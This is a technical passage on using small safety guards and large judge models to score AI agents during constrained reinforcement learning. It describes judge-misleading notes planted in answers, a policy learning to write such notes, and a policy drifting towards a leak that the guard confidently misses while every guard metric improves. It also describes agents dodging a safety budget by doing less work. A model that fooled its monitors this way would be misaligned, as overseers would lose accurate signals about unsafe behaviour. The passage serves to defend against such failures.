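Subramanian also tested whether adding a note to the evaluator in an answer could mislead the judge. The note reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for five of the lightweight scorers, but between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine, including 23.3% for JEV. Among judges that write their verdicts, the figure was 0.4% to 2.3% for larger models and 77.3% for one with 4 billion parameters. Neither small size nor the lack of written reasoning reliably predicts robustness, so it has to be measured for each model.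 An attacker could put such a note in a supplier's invoice, and a policy in training could learn to write one itself if that lowered its penalties.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from skipping reasoning. In a comparison of models with 4 billion parameters, one that reasoned before its verdict scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, 15.7 points above a scorer that used a checklist. But it took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for the checklist scorer. Na found no benefit from reasoning in chat moderation, so the gain depends on the task.

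### Whether a weaker judge trains a worse policy

A less accurate judge doesn't necessarily produce a worse policy. Xie and colleagues tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter model on science questions with five different judges supplying the reward. Only the judge changed between runs, while the training data and GRPO settings stayed fixed. GPT-4o then scored the trained policies against the rubrics.

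| Judge used for the reward | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | n/a | 0.232 |
| 0.6-billion-parameter probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7-billion-parameter probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4-billion-parameter probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8-billion-parameter probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8-billion-parameter judge that writes verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

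Agreement is measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. The probe that agreed best with GPT-4o produced the worst policy of the five, while the judge that agreed least produced the second best. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many of the policy's answers scores close to the limit. When the answers in a group score almost the same, GRPO has little basis for favoring the better ones. The table has only one trained policy for each judge, so chance differences between runs may also explain some of the ordering.

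The 1.7-billion-parameter probe took 2.33 hours to judge responses, while the larger judge that wrote verdicts took 24.98 hours. The whole run took 8 hours 52 minutes with the probe and 11 hours 12 minutes with the larger judge. Labelling the probe's 500 training responses with GPT-4o cost about $2.43.

The comparison favours the probes in one respect. GPT-4o supplied their training labels and also scored the final policies, so a policy that learned GPT-4o's preferences would score higher. The larger judge was not trained on those labels.

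Two other results suggest that the improvement from training was real. Human annotators preferred the probe-trained policy's answers to the original model's in 72 of 100 cases, and the policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a separate set of science questions, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Neither test included the policy trained by the larger judge, so the evidence that the small judge was better still comes from GPT-4o's scores.

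The probe was also less reliable outside its training data. A version trained on science rubrics had a macro-F1 of 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. Xie and colleagues warn that safety-critical expert settings may need further calibration and checks.

### Judge size when the environment checks the result

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison that uses agents. In PROVER, its method, a judge compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and picks a short segment that may have made the difference. The training code then restores the environment to its state just before the segment and runs the policy eight times from there, and does the same from just after the segment. If the policy succeeds more often from the later point, the actions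 in the segment get extra credit equal to the difference in success rates.

The table compares 4-billion-parameter policies trained with different judges. It gives the percentage of tasks each policy completed or questions it answered correctly in three environments, and the average.

| How the segment was chosen | Household tasks | Online shopping | Search questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
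| No segment, plain GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 |
| At random | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 94.8 | 46.2 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.3 | 47.2 | 43.8 | 62.4 |

Having a judge helped, but the largest one didn't produce the best policy in any environment. On the search questions, 58.5% to 72.4% of the segments chosen by judges raised the measured success rate, compared with 19.5% of random segments. If a judge picks a segment that makes no difference, the extra runs often show this, and the segment gets no credit. But a guard's mistakes go straight into the policy update, so this result is weak evidence about how accurate a guard has to be.

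Jung and colleagues also tested a closer comparison, CriticSearch, in which a language model labels each action as useful or not and training uses those labels directly. With GPT-5.4 mini as the critic, CriticSearch raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's average from 60.1 to 62.3, but raised the 2-billion-parameter policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.3. With the same judge model, PROVER brought the smaller policy's average to 59.4. Direct labels can therefore help an agent learn, but checking them against outcomes worked better on average.

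### Why safety costs may behave differently

Both training studies measured task quality. For safety, there is usually no outcome to check the guard against, since the environment gives full reward whether or not the bank sheet leaks. A sandbox with planted attacks could provide such an outcome. The trainer could restart the office agent repeatedly from just before and just after its search for the bank sheet, then compare how often each set of runs leaks the file. The difference would estimate how much the search raises the risk of a leak. This method needs a reliable test for the leak, so it would work for known attacks but not for unplanned hazards.

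Unsafe actions are also much rarer than poor answers. In the invented run, a hazard that makes up a tenth of the unsafe actions would appear about 15 times among 15,360 actions. A guard that misses it every time loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, but the policy gets no penalty for that hazard.

Harmful actions that the guard misses may also earn more reward. Suppose the office agent can finish faster by copying the whole finance folder to a public link, and the guard consistently misses this. If the copying helps the agent complete more tasks, GRPO will make it more common. A similar blind spot in a quality judge might leave answers slightly incomplete, but this one lets through the harm the guard is meant to catch.

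A direct test would be to train two copies of the same policy, one on the judge's scores and one on the guard's, and then count each copy's unsafe actions with checks that depend on neither model. At GPT-6's price for short items, the judge's verdicts for 50 updates of the invented run would cost about $9,400. If unsafe actions occurred independently, 2,000 test episodes per policy would be enough to distinguish an average of 0.15 unsafe actions per episode from 0.20.

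## How the guard's errors change constrained training

The training code uses the guard's scores in two ways. The policy update depends on how the scores rank attempts at the same task, and the multiplier rule depends on their average. Han treats the two uses separately because a guard can be good enough for one but not the other.

Suppose the planted instruction in the supplier's invoice adds 0.4 to the guard's total score for all eight attempts at the invoice task, including those that ignore the instruction. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the extra 0.4 cancels out of the policy update. It still raises the average that the multiplier rule uses, where it counts as unsafe behaviour. If the guard instead swaps the scores of a leaking attempt and a clean one, the average is still correct, but the update penalizes the clean attempt and makes the leak more likely.

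A higher multiplier can't correct a ranking error, because it only increases the penalty on the actions the guard flags. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic answer checkers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. GRPO would also amplify a high-reward unsafe action that the guard always passes.

### Where the multiplier comes to rest

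Let $h$ be the policy's true average cost and $b$ the guard's mean bias, so that the guard's average is $h+b$. The multiplier rule then adds $\eta(h+b-d)$ at each update. Ignoring sampling noise, Han shows that the multiplier can stop moving in only three states:

- **Settled.** Between zero and the cap, the multiplier stops only if $h+b=d$. The true cost is then $h=d-b$, the budget minus the mean bias.
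- **Switched off.** At zero, it stays put if $h+b\le d$. The training code then ignores safety costs, and the true cost can be anything up to $d-b$.
- **Stuck at the cap.** At the cap, it stays put if $h+b\ge d$. The cap then determines how strongly training penalizes unsafe actions, whatever the budget.

This follows from the multiplier rule alone, so it applies to agents as well as to the single responses that Han studied. A training run may still end before it reaches any of these states.

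Suppose a budget allows 2% of actions to be unsafe, or 0.6 per 30-action episode, and the guard marks each action with a yes-or-no flag. As with the judge's labels, the share of actions flagged is $rq+f(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of actions that are unsafe, and $r$ and $f$ are now the guard's recall and false-positive rate.

| | Guard that flags too much | Guard that flags too little |
|---|---|---|
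| True rate of unsafe actions | 1% | 4% |
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Rate the guard reports | 5.85% | 1.70% |
| Mean bias | +4.85 points | −2.30 points |
| Multiplier | Climbs to the cap | Falls to zero |

In the first case, the policy uses only half its budget, but the guard counts 1.76 flags per episode against an allowance of 0.6. With Han's step size of 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.58 per update and reaches its cap of 10 after 18 updates. Becoming safer can't stop this rise, because the guard would still flag 5% of a perfectly safe policy's actions. The policy can lower its reported rate further only by avoiding harmless actions that the guard tends to flag. For example, the office agent might stop sending emails and leave the accountant without a total.

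In the second case, the policy is at twice its budget, but the multiplier falls to zero and training continues on the task reward alone. Setting the reported rate equal to the budget gives the true rate at which the constraint would start to act:

$$h=\frac{d-f}{r-f}.$$

With this guard, training settles at a true violation rate of 4.8%, more than twice the 2% budget. With a guard that has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it would settle at 1.1%, below the budget.

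The same arithmetic works when the guard outputs probabilities, with $r$ as its average score on unsafe actions and $f$ as its average score on safe ones. An average of 0.02 on safe actions would use up the whole 2% budget even if the agent took no unsafe actions.

### Correcting the average

A trainer who knows the guard's two error rates can solve for the true rate $q$ from the reported rate $\hat{q}$:

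$$q=\frac{\hat{q}-f}{r-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the first case it gives $(5.85-5)/(90-5)=1\%$, and in the second $(1.70-0.1)/(40-0.1)=4\%$. If the multiplier rule uses the corrected rate, the multiplier falls in the first case and rises in the second, as it should.

The trainer has to estimate both error rates from labelled actions, and small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected rate. If the false-positive rate in the first case is 5% but the trainer measures 4%, the corrected rate is 2.2%, and the multiplier rises when it should fall. If the trainer measures 6%, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to correct a language model's comparisons of review comments, sets negative rates to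 zero. Measuring a 5% false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points takes about 7,600 labelled safe actions.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall is not much higher than the false-positive rate, because it divides by the difference between the two. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language-model judge on agents that handle customer transactions over several turns. In one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from that result. With a recall of about 20% and an unknown false-positive rate, even a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%.

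A simpler method is to measure the guard's mean bias on a random labelled sample and subtract it from the guard's average on the full data. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large samples this gives a more precise estimate than the error-rate correction. The paper's formulas also show when the guard's average is worth using. The table applies them to 2,000 labelled actions and the guard's flags on another 15,360, with a true rate of 1% and a recall of 90%.

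| Estimate of the true rate | Standard error, 5% false positives | Standard error, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 0.62 points | 0.14 points |
| Subtracting the mean bias | 0.53 points | 0.13 points |
| Average of the 2,000 labels alone | 0.22 points | 0.22 points |

With 5% false positives, the guard's average adds more noise than information, so the trainer would do better to estimate the rate from the labels alone. Chen and colleagues also describe a tuned version that gives the guard's average less weight when it is less informative. Here the best weight is about 0.13, with a standard error of 0.21 points, barely better than the labels alone. Such a guard could still help rank attempts in the policy update.

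The error-rate correction's measurements can stay valid as the policy becomes safer, whereas a bias measured at the start of training would soon be out of date. In the second case, with the same recall and false-positive rate, the mean bias is −2.3 points when 4% of actions are unsafe but only −0.5 points when 1% are. The two error rates can also drift, so the trainer has to keep checking them against an audit sample. All of these corrections treat the judge's labels as the truth, so they bring the average to the judge's rate but leave in the judge's mistakes.

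Correcting the flags doesn't help the group comparison, because the formula subtracts one constant from every flag and divides the result by another, and GRPO's standardisation undoes both steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) points this out for right-or-wrong task rewards, where the corrected update can be identical to the uncorrected one. The correction should therefore be applied in the multiplier rule.

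### Fitting an order-preserving curve

When the guard gives probabilities, the trainer can correct the whole scale instead of a single average. Han does this with an *isotonic map*, a curve fitted to the judge's labels that never falls as the guard's raw score rises. The usual method sorts the labelled examples by raw score and starts with each one's label, 0 or 1, as its corrected value. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives both their average, repeating until no value is lower than the one before it.

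For example, suppose six actions with raw scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third and fourth labels are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.5, which gives corrected scores of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. This preserves the total, so the average corrected score equals the average label on the data used for fitting.

Han fitted one map for each question put to the scorer, using 200 labelled responses per question. On other labelled responses, the map cut the scorer's bias on refusals from 0.16 to about 0.01. But roughly a fifth of the responses to harmful prompts in Han's training data were harmful, so 200 labels included about 40 harmful examples. If 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe, 200 random labels would include about two unsafe actions. Finding 40 would take about 4,000 labels, or about $49 at the price *JEV-as-a-Judge*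 measured for GPT-6 on short items.

The map only works where there are enough examples, so the choice of responses matters. Han sampled responses throughout a training run that had no budget, because the scorer's bias on harmful responses changed as the policy learned. The scorer's bias on refusals stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

The map gives some different raw scores the same corrected value, as with 0.30 and 0.40 above, which removes information that GRPO could use to compare attempts. Han's base reward also uses the scorer, so Han kept the raw scores there and used the corrected ones only for the penalty and the multiplier rule. With JEV as the scorer, putting corrected scores into the base reward as well raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.7% to 7.0% in one seed.

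The office agent's reward comes from the environment, so the guard's scores affect training only through the cost. If the training code standardises the costs within each group, a trainer could use raw scores for those costs and corrected scores in the multiplier rule. Han applied the map to the scores in both places, so this combination would need its own test.

### Why the multiplier may not reach the policy

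Even with a perfectly calibrated guard, the multiplier can rise without changing the policy. In Han's setup, the base reward for a response to a harmful prompt is $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the scorer's probability that response $i$ is harmful. Subtracting the penalty $\lambda p_i$ gives

$$r_i=1-(1+\lambda)p_i.$$

With $\bar{p}$ and $s_p$ as the mean and standard deviation of the group's probabilities, the standardised advantage is

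$$A_i=\frac{-(1+\lambda)(p_i-\bar{p})}{(1+\lambda)\,s_p}=-\frac{p_i-\bar{p}}{s_p}.$$

The multiplier cancels, so a value of 10 has the same effect on these prompts as a value of zero.

For the office agent, the multiplier cancels completely only when all attempts at a task earn the same reward. In other groups it cancels partly, and Girgis and colleagues derive the weights that standardisation gives to reward and cost. If $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_S$ are the group's standard deviations of reward, cost and penalised reward, the standardised reward has weight $\sigma_R/\sigma_S$ and the standardised cost has weight $\lambda\sigma_C/\sigma_S$. The table gives these weights for the earlier group of four attempts at the invoice task, where one fails and one of the three successes leaks the bank sheet.

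| Multiplier | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.03 |

Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 barely strengthens the penalty. It mostly removes the task reward from the group with a leak, while groups without one still push the policy towards higher reward at full strength.

Small multipliers can have the opposite problem, giving the cost too much weight. When all attempts earn the same reward, the cost has a weight of 1 even if the multiplier is 0.01. Girgis and colleagues saw this in a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. When they combined reward and cost before standardising them, the rate of stepping on lava fell to nearly zero, although the budget allowed 1% and the learned multipliers stayed small. Standardising them separately let the rate rise towards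 the budget.

One fix is to skip the division by the standard deviation, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does. The advantage in Han's example is then $-(1+\lambda)(p_i-\bar{p})$, so the penalty grows with the multiplier. But groups with small differences in reward then produce small updates. When trained this way without any budget, Han's policies still gave harmful responses to 13.1% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% after the same number of steps of standard GRPO.

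The other repair, used in Constrained GRPO, is to standardise reward and cost separately, so that each step in the multiplier has the same effect on the cost's weight. Girgis and colleagues tested it on driving and school mathematics as well as the grid world. The driving policy had to stay on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. On real scenes it did so in 92.8%, compared with 88.7% when reward and cost were combined before standardising. In mathematics, where the reward favoured short answers and correctness was one of the constraints, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 88.7% of the time instead of 73.1%. The costs in these tests came from simulators and fixed checks, so the results show that the repair helps when the costs are accurate.

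Standardising costs separately can amplify noise when the guard outputs probabilities. Suppose none of the eight attempts at a task does anything unsafe, and their total scores differ by only a few hundredths. Dividing by that spread magnifies the differences, and an attempt one standard deviation above the mean gets a penalty of $\lambda$. With plain flags, if one attempt in eight leaks, the leak gets a penalty of $2.65\lambda$. Meaningless differences between safe attempts can therefore produce penalties over a third as large as the one for a real leak. Setting a minimum value for the spread would limit this. Using flags would too, because a group without any flags has no spread and gets no penalty.

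### Testing calibrated budgets

Han tested the isotonic map and the two repairs on Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that answers requests containing images and text. The scorer was the open 4-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. One budget limited harmful responses to harmful prompts to 10%, and another limited refusals of harmless prompts to 10%. Each run lasted 80 steps, and in each step the model gave four responses to each of eight prompts.

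A separate language model then judged the policies' responses to 1,037 adversarial prompts that were not used in training. It also counted refusals of 100 harmless queries chosen because they look risky. The trained policies' results are averages over three seeds. Both budgeted versions use Constrained GRPO's advantages.

| Training | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless queries |
|---|---|---|
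| None | 17.1% | 3.0% |
| Standard GRPO without a budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets with raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets with calibrated scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The raw scores failed the same way as the guard that flags too much. Because of the scorer's bias on refusals, meeting the 10% budget would have required a refusal rate of −6%. The refusal multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 in every run, even though the policy refused only about 2% of harmless queries. The high multiplier pushed the policy to refuse less, while the other budget pushed it to refuse harmful requests. After calibration, the refusal multiplier stayed near zero.

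Calibration lowered harm in every seed but slightly increased unnecessary refusals. On the 100 harmless queries that look risky, the refusal rate was 2.7 points higher than with standard GRPO, or about three more refusals. On a larger pool of 400 harmless queries, the rate stayed at 2% or below. Han also tested the untrained model with an instruction to decline harmful requests. This cut harmful responses to 5.0%, close to the calibrated result, but the model refused 25% of the 100 risky-looking queries.

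Loosening the refusal budget by hand worked less well than calibration. In one seed without the division by the standard deviation, Han raised it from 0.10 to 0.26 to allow for the bias. The policy then gave harmful responses to 9.5% of prompts, compared with 7.1% after calibration. Changing the budget corrected only one of the two averages, and the scorer had also underestimated harm by 0.24 early in training.

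Both repairs to the advantage lowered harm. With calibrated scores but ordinary GRPO standardisation, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without lowering harm, which ended at 10.2% over three seeds. Skipping the division by the standard deviation brought harm down to 6.1%. Constrained GRPO lowered it further, to 4.8%, but moved the policy about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence.

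### Changing the average without changing the ranking

Han also tested the three resting states directly by raising every score to a power, which changes the scores' average but not their order. These runs used JEV as the scorer and skipped the division by the standard deviation. The changed scores affected only the penalty and the multiplier rule.

| Scores used | State of the harm multiplier | Harmful responses, three seeds |
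|---|---|---|
| $p^{0.3}$, too high | Stuck at the cap of 10 | 7.1% |
| Raw | Between zero and the cap | 7.5% |
| Isotonic map | Between zero and the cap | 5.8% |
| $p^3$, too low | Switched off | 12.2% |

Every seed ended in the predicted state. Scores that were too low were the most damaging and left the policy slightly worse than the 11.0% it reached without any budget. Scores that were too high didn't make this policy more harmful than the raw scores did, but the refusal multiplier also reached its cap, so the two penalties partly opposed each other. If an agent had only a safety budget, only its task reward would counteract a needless penalty.

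An unnecessary penalty can even increase harm. Han trained an 8-billion-parameter policy that already met both budgets. The penalty multipliers stayed inactive with calibrated scores, but with raw scores the rate of harmful responses rose from 3.7% to 4.7%.

These results show that the average score controls the multiplier, but they are weaker evidence that the policy ends up exactly at the budget. In one calibrated run, the true rate of harmful responses to training prompts was 3.2% over the last 20 steps, well below the 10% budget. The corrected scores were within 3 percentage points of the true rate, so the multiplier should still have been falling when training ended. In another run, with a 5% budget and JEV's raw scores, the estimated rate was still 9% and the multiplier was still rising at the last step. Han reports that the multiplier settled in a longer, 120-step run.

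The final value of the multiplier is also a poor guide to the right fixed penalty. In one run with a 10% budget, the harm multiplier peaked at about 2 and ended at 1.42. The resulting policy gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time. Training with a fixed weight of 2 gave a rate of 8.1%, but a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as training without a budget. Much of the policy's improvement seems to have come from the stronger penalty in the middle of training.

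The separate judge both labelled the data for the calibration map and evaluated the final policies, so calibration could have taught the policies that judge's preferences. Han checked this by fitting a map to labels from Llama-3.3-70B instead. The resulting policies gave harmful responses 6.6% of the time, close to the 6.1% with the original map. A person who labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts mostly agreed with the judge (kappa 0.85). Applying that person's labels to the full results did not change the order of the training methods.

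Han's experiment scored single responses, not the separate actions of an agent. Han knew in advance which prompts were harmful and applied the harm budget only to those. The office agent gets a harmless request and encounters the attack later, so the guard has to score every action in every episode. Because few of those actions are unsafe, the average is more sensitive to false positives. The paper is a preprint, and a language-model agent wrote and ran its code under Han's direction, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

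### What frequent scores can teach

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, show that frequent scores can add little to the multiplier rule, which uses only their average. In their driving simulators, the environment reports a cost only when the car collides. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text description, to compare frames with phrases such as one describing a racing car about to hit a barrier. Scores for desirable descriptions increased the reward. They averaged the scores for undesirable descriptions and used that average in the multiplier rule alongside the real collision cost.

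With $\eta_2$ as the weight on the average CLIP score $\bar{c}$ and $\tau$ as a reference level, the multiplier settles when the true cost is

$$J_C=d+\eta_2(\tau-\bar{c}).$$

The CLIP score therefore only shifts the budget. With a weight of 0.01, a reference level of 0.5 and an average score of 0.624, it tightened a budget of 25 by about 0.001. In 189 training runs, removing the score from the multiplier rule would have changed the multiplier by at most 0.00036. Tetteh and Fleming point out that averaging discards the order of events, so even a perfect warning signal, once averaged, couldn't show the policy when a collision was coming.

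Tetteh and Fleming found that the CLIP scores also gave no advance warning of collisions in a racing simulator. A useful warning score should be higher just before a collision, with an AUROC above 0.5. The CLIP scores had AUROCs between 0.15 and 0.50 over windows of 1 to 40 steps, though they could partly recognise a collision already in progress. A safety guard could have the same weakness if it flags the email that leaks the bank sheet but not the search that led to it, so a trainer should measure its recall separately on preparatory steps.

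Adding the CLIP scores to the reward had mixed effects on safety. In the hardest of three settings in the MetaDrive simulator, the share of episodes with more than four times the allowed cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. In the easiest setting it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and in the medium setting it did not clearly change.

Some of the improvement in the hardest setting may have come from the agent driving less. With the CLIP scores, 28.6% of episodes had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2% without them. In the racing simulator, no policy completed a single stage of the route, and the policies with lower costs had mostly travelled shorter distances. An office agent could likewise meet its safety budget by leaving the invoices unopened, so a trainer has to compare policies on completed tasks as well as unsafe actions.

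*SafeDojo* uses frequent scores more directly. At each control step, its small safety model predicts the chance that a robot will touch an obstacle. The training code averages the 16 highest predictions in each attempt and uses the result in both the group comparison and the multiplier rule. This keeps many tiny scores on safe steps from adding up to a large total. It also means that a budget of 0.2 limits the average predicted risk of the riskiest steps, not the rate of collisions. In the simulated setting used for training, the share of tasks completed without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the strongest alternative. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the per-step scores.

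## Sending some actions back to the large judge

A trainer can combine the two models by *escalation*, in which the guard scores every action and the doubtful ones go to the judge, whose verdict replaces the guard's score. A simple rule is to escalate every action that the guard scores between 0.1 and 0.9. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to an object detector from 2001, in which a fast first layer rejected most of the negative examples and passed ambiguous examples to slower layers.

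If the guard costs $c_g$ per action, the judge costs $c_J$ per escalated action, and a share $e$ of actions go to the judge, the average cost per action is

$$C = c_g + e\,c_J.$$

When the judge costs 277 times as much as the guard, scoring every action with the guard and escalating 5% to the judge costs $1/277 + 0.05$, or about 5.4%, of what judging everything would. In the invented run, at the prices for short items, that is about $5,000 instead of $93,600, and the guard accounts for only about $340 of it.

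Escalated actions can cost more to judge than the average action. In one test in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, JEV passed 31.5% of items to GPT-6, but the total cost was 41% of the cost of using GPT-6 for every item. The published fees imply that GPT-6 costs nearly three times as much per item on the harder of the two benchmarks, and JEV escalated items from that benchmark more often. An agent's late actions could raise the cost in the same way because they have long histories.

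### Whether low confidence marks the errors

Escalation helps only if the small model is unsure when it is wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested this on finished text, comparing JEV with fourteen language models and two reward models on 5,172 judgments: 1,850 choices between two responses, 3,000 checks of an answer against supplied evidence, 150 checks of a final answer against a reference, and 172 easy controls. On the first two kinds, JEV ranked eighth of the fifteen language-model judges, 1.7 points behind GPT-6. 95% of JEV's calls finished within 0.24 seconds, compared with 3.86 seconds for GPT-6.

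JEV's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it chooses. If that confidence reaches a threshold, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the item without seeing JEV's answer. The researchers first chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs of responses and applied it to recorded verdicts on 1,610 other pairs. They then ran the procedure live on two new sets with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, each chosen using 100 labelled pairs.

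| Test pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Combined | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, ordinary preferences | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench, difficult correctness | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| PPE correctness, live | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench with new responses, live | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |

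JEV and GPT-6 together beat GPT-6 alone on RewardBench because the two models made different mistakes. On the harder sets, the combination kept all or nearly all of GPT-6's accuracy but saved much less. JEV did about as well as GPT-6 when the answer was evident from the text, but trailed by 13 to 28 points on code, mathematics and logic puzzles. An email to an address that the user never mentioned resembles the tasks where the answer is evident from the text, while a shell script that might delete the invoices is more like the code and logic tasks. The paper did not test agent steps, so the right escalation rate for them is unknown.

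Subramanian found a similar split with Claude Opus 5.5 as the stronger judge. On LLMBar, a test of judging instruction following, the combination matched Opus's 91.7% accuracy by escalating 17% of items. On JudgeBench, it was still about two points behind Opus after escalating 60%.

Choosing the escalation threshold by accuracy can fail when unsafe actions are rare. *JEV-as-a-Judge* recommends the cheapest threshold that loses at most two points of accuracy relative to the stronger judge, even under a pessimistic estimate of the loss. But if 1% of actions were unsafe, a guard that confidently called every action safe would lose only one point. A random sample of 100 labels would contain no unsafe actions 37% of the time, and the rule would then accept that guard without escalation. A trainer should therefore choose the threshold by the recall and mean bias of the combined scores, using enough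 unsafe examples to measure both.

### Escalating suspicious actions

An uncertainty rule can also miss actions that the large judge should check. If 1% of actions are unsafe, an action that a calibrated guard scores at 0.08 is eight times as likely to be unsafe as the average action. The rule may still skip it, because the score counts as 92% confidence that the action is safe. An alternative is to escalate every action that scores above a low threshold, including those with scores near 1.

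Anthropic's classifiers for its Claude chat models work this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions that block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In the first, a small classifier screened every exchange and sent about 10% to a larger one that cost roughly three times as much to run. By the cost formula, this setup costs $0.33 + 0.10 = 43\%$ as much as using the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that cost. The system was 5.4 times cheaper than an earlier single classifier, but a threefold saving came just from using a more efficient large classifier.

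The production version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system used about one-fortieth of the compute of the earlier single classifier. The system refused 0.05% of production queries, and testers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts to break it. These figures come from screening conversations with a fixed model, so they show the compute savings but not how the system would behave if its scores were used to train an agent.

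The same approach would remove most of the damage from the guard that flags too much. With 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, that guard flags about 899 of the 15,360 actions in an update, 760 of them wrongly. Sending all 899 to GPT-6 would cost about $11 per update, compared with $187 for sending all 15,360. If the judge were always right, the false flags would disappear and the mean bias would fall from +4.85 percentage points to −0.1. The remaining error would come from the about 15 unsafe actions that the guard missed.

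A trainer can also train a separate model to decide what to escalate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeRoute* for two chat-moderation guards with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They reasoned that escalation doesn't help when both guards would make the same mistake, and that the small guard's uncertainty can't identify these cases. They labelled each training example 1 if the small guard was wrong and the large one right, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a small network to predict this label from the small guard's final internal state. Because few examples were labelled 1, they added paraphrases of the training data.

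The router picked out these examples with an average F1 of 0.50 across six test sets, compared with 0.35 for a rule that escalated examples the small guard scored between about 0.11 and 0.89. Adjusting the temperature of the small guard's scores before applying the rule lowered the rule's F1 to 0.17. Lee and colleagues report that the router added less delay than the uncertainty rules when the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard was the large guard.

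A perfect router would have sent only 5.09% of one test set to the large guard and reached an F1 of 0.81 on harmful content, compared with 0.67 for the small guard alone and 0.71 for the large guard alone. This is an upper limit because a perfect router needs the correct answers in advance. In a pipeline that treats the judge's labels as the truth, the router would only have to predict whether the judge disagrees with the small guard.

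### Confident misses

In the earlier example, the guard missed the office agent copying the finance folder to a public link. If the guard scored that action at 0.01, neither an uncertainty rule nor a suspicion rule would send it to the judge. A router might, but only if its training data included similar misses. *Exstill* (2026), which describes several deployed safety classifiers, notes that two-stage systems have this limit because the strong classifier gets only what the first screen flags.

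Training can make the problem worse. As penalties reduce the unsafe actions that the guard recognises, its average score falls, fewer actions go to the judge, and the multiplier shrinks. Every measurement that depends on the guard improves, even if the copying becomes more common. The policy can settle on behaviour that the guard scores confidently but wrongly.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that, on fixed data, verdicts with at least 90% confidence accounted for only 19% of JEV's errors on RewardBench and 11% on JudgeBench. But the share of confident verdicts that were wrong rose from 1.5% when the better of two answers was more elaborate to 7.9% when the worse one was. On long answers with no reference text, JEV agreed with the labels only 53.5% of the time, although its average confidence was 91%.

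### Auditing a random sample

The remedy is an *audit sample*, a random selection of actions that the judge labels regardless of the guard's score. It has to include actions the guard scored near zero. Auditing 400 of the 15,360 actions in each update would cost about $4.90, or $2,400 over the run.

If the copying makes up 0.1% of actions, an audit of 400 actions has a 33% chance of including at least one case, and ten such audits have a 98% chance. If the judge recognises the hazard, the trainer has a labelled example of what the guard misses and can add it to the guard's retraining data.

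The audit also gives an estimate of the true rate that the guard's bias can't distort. With $g_i$ as the guard's score for each of $N$ actions and $y_j$ as the judge's label for each of $n$ audited ones, the estimate is

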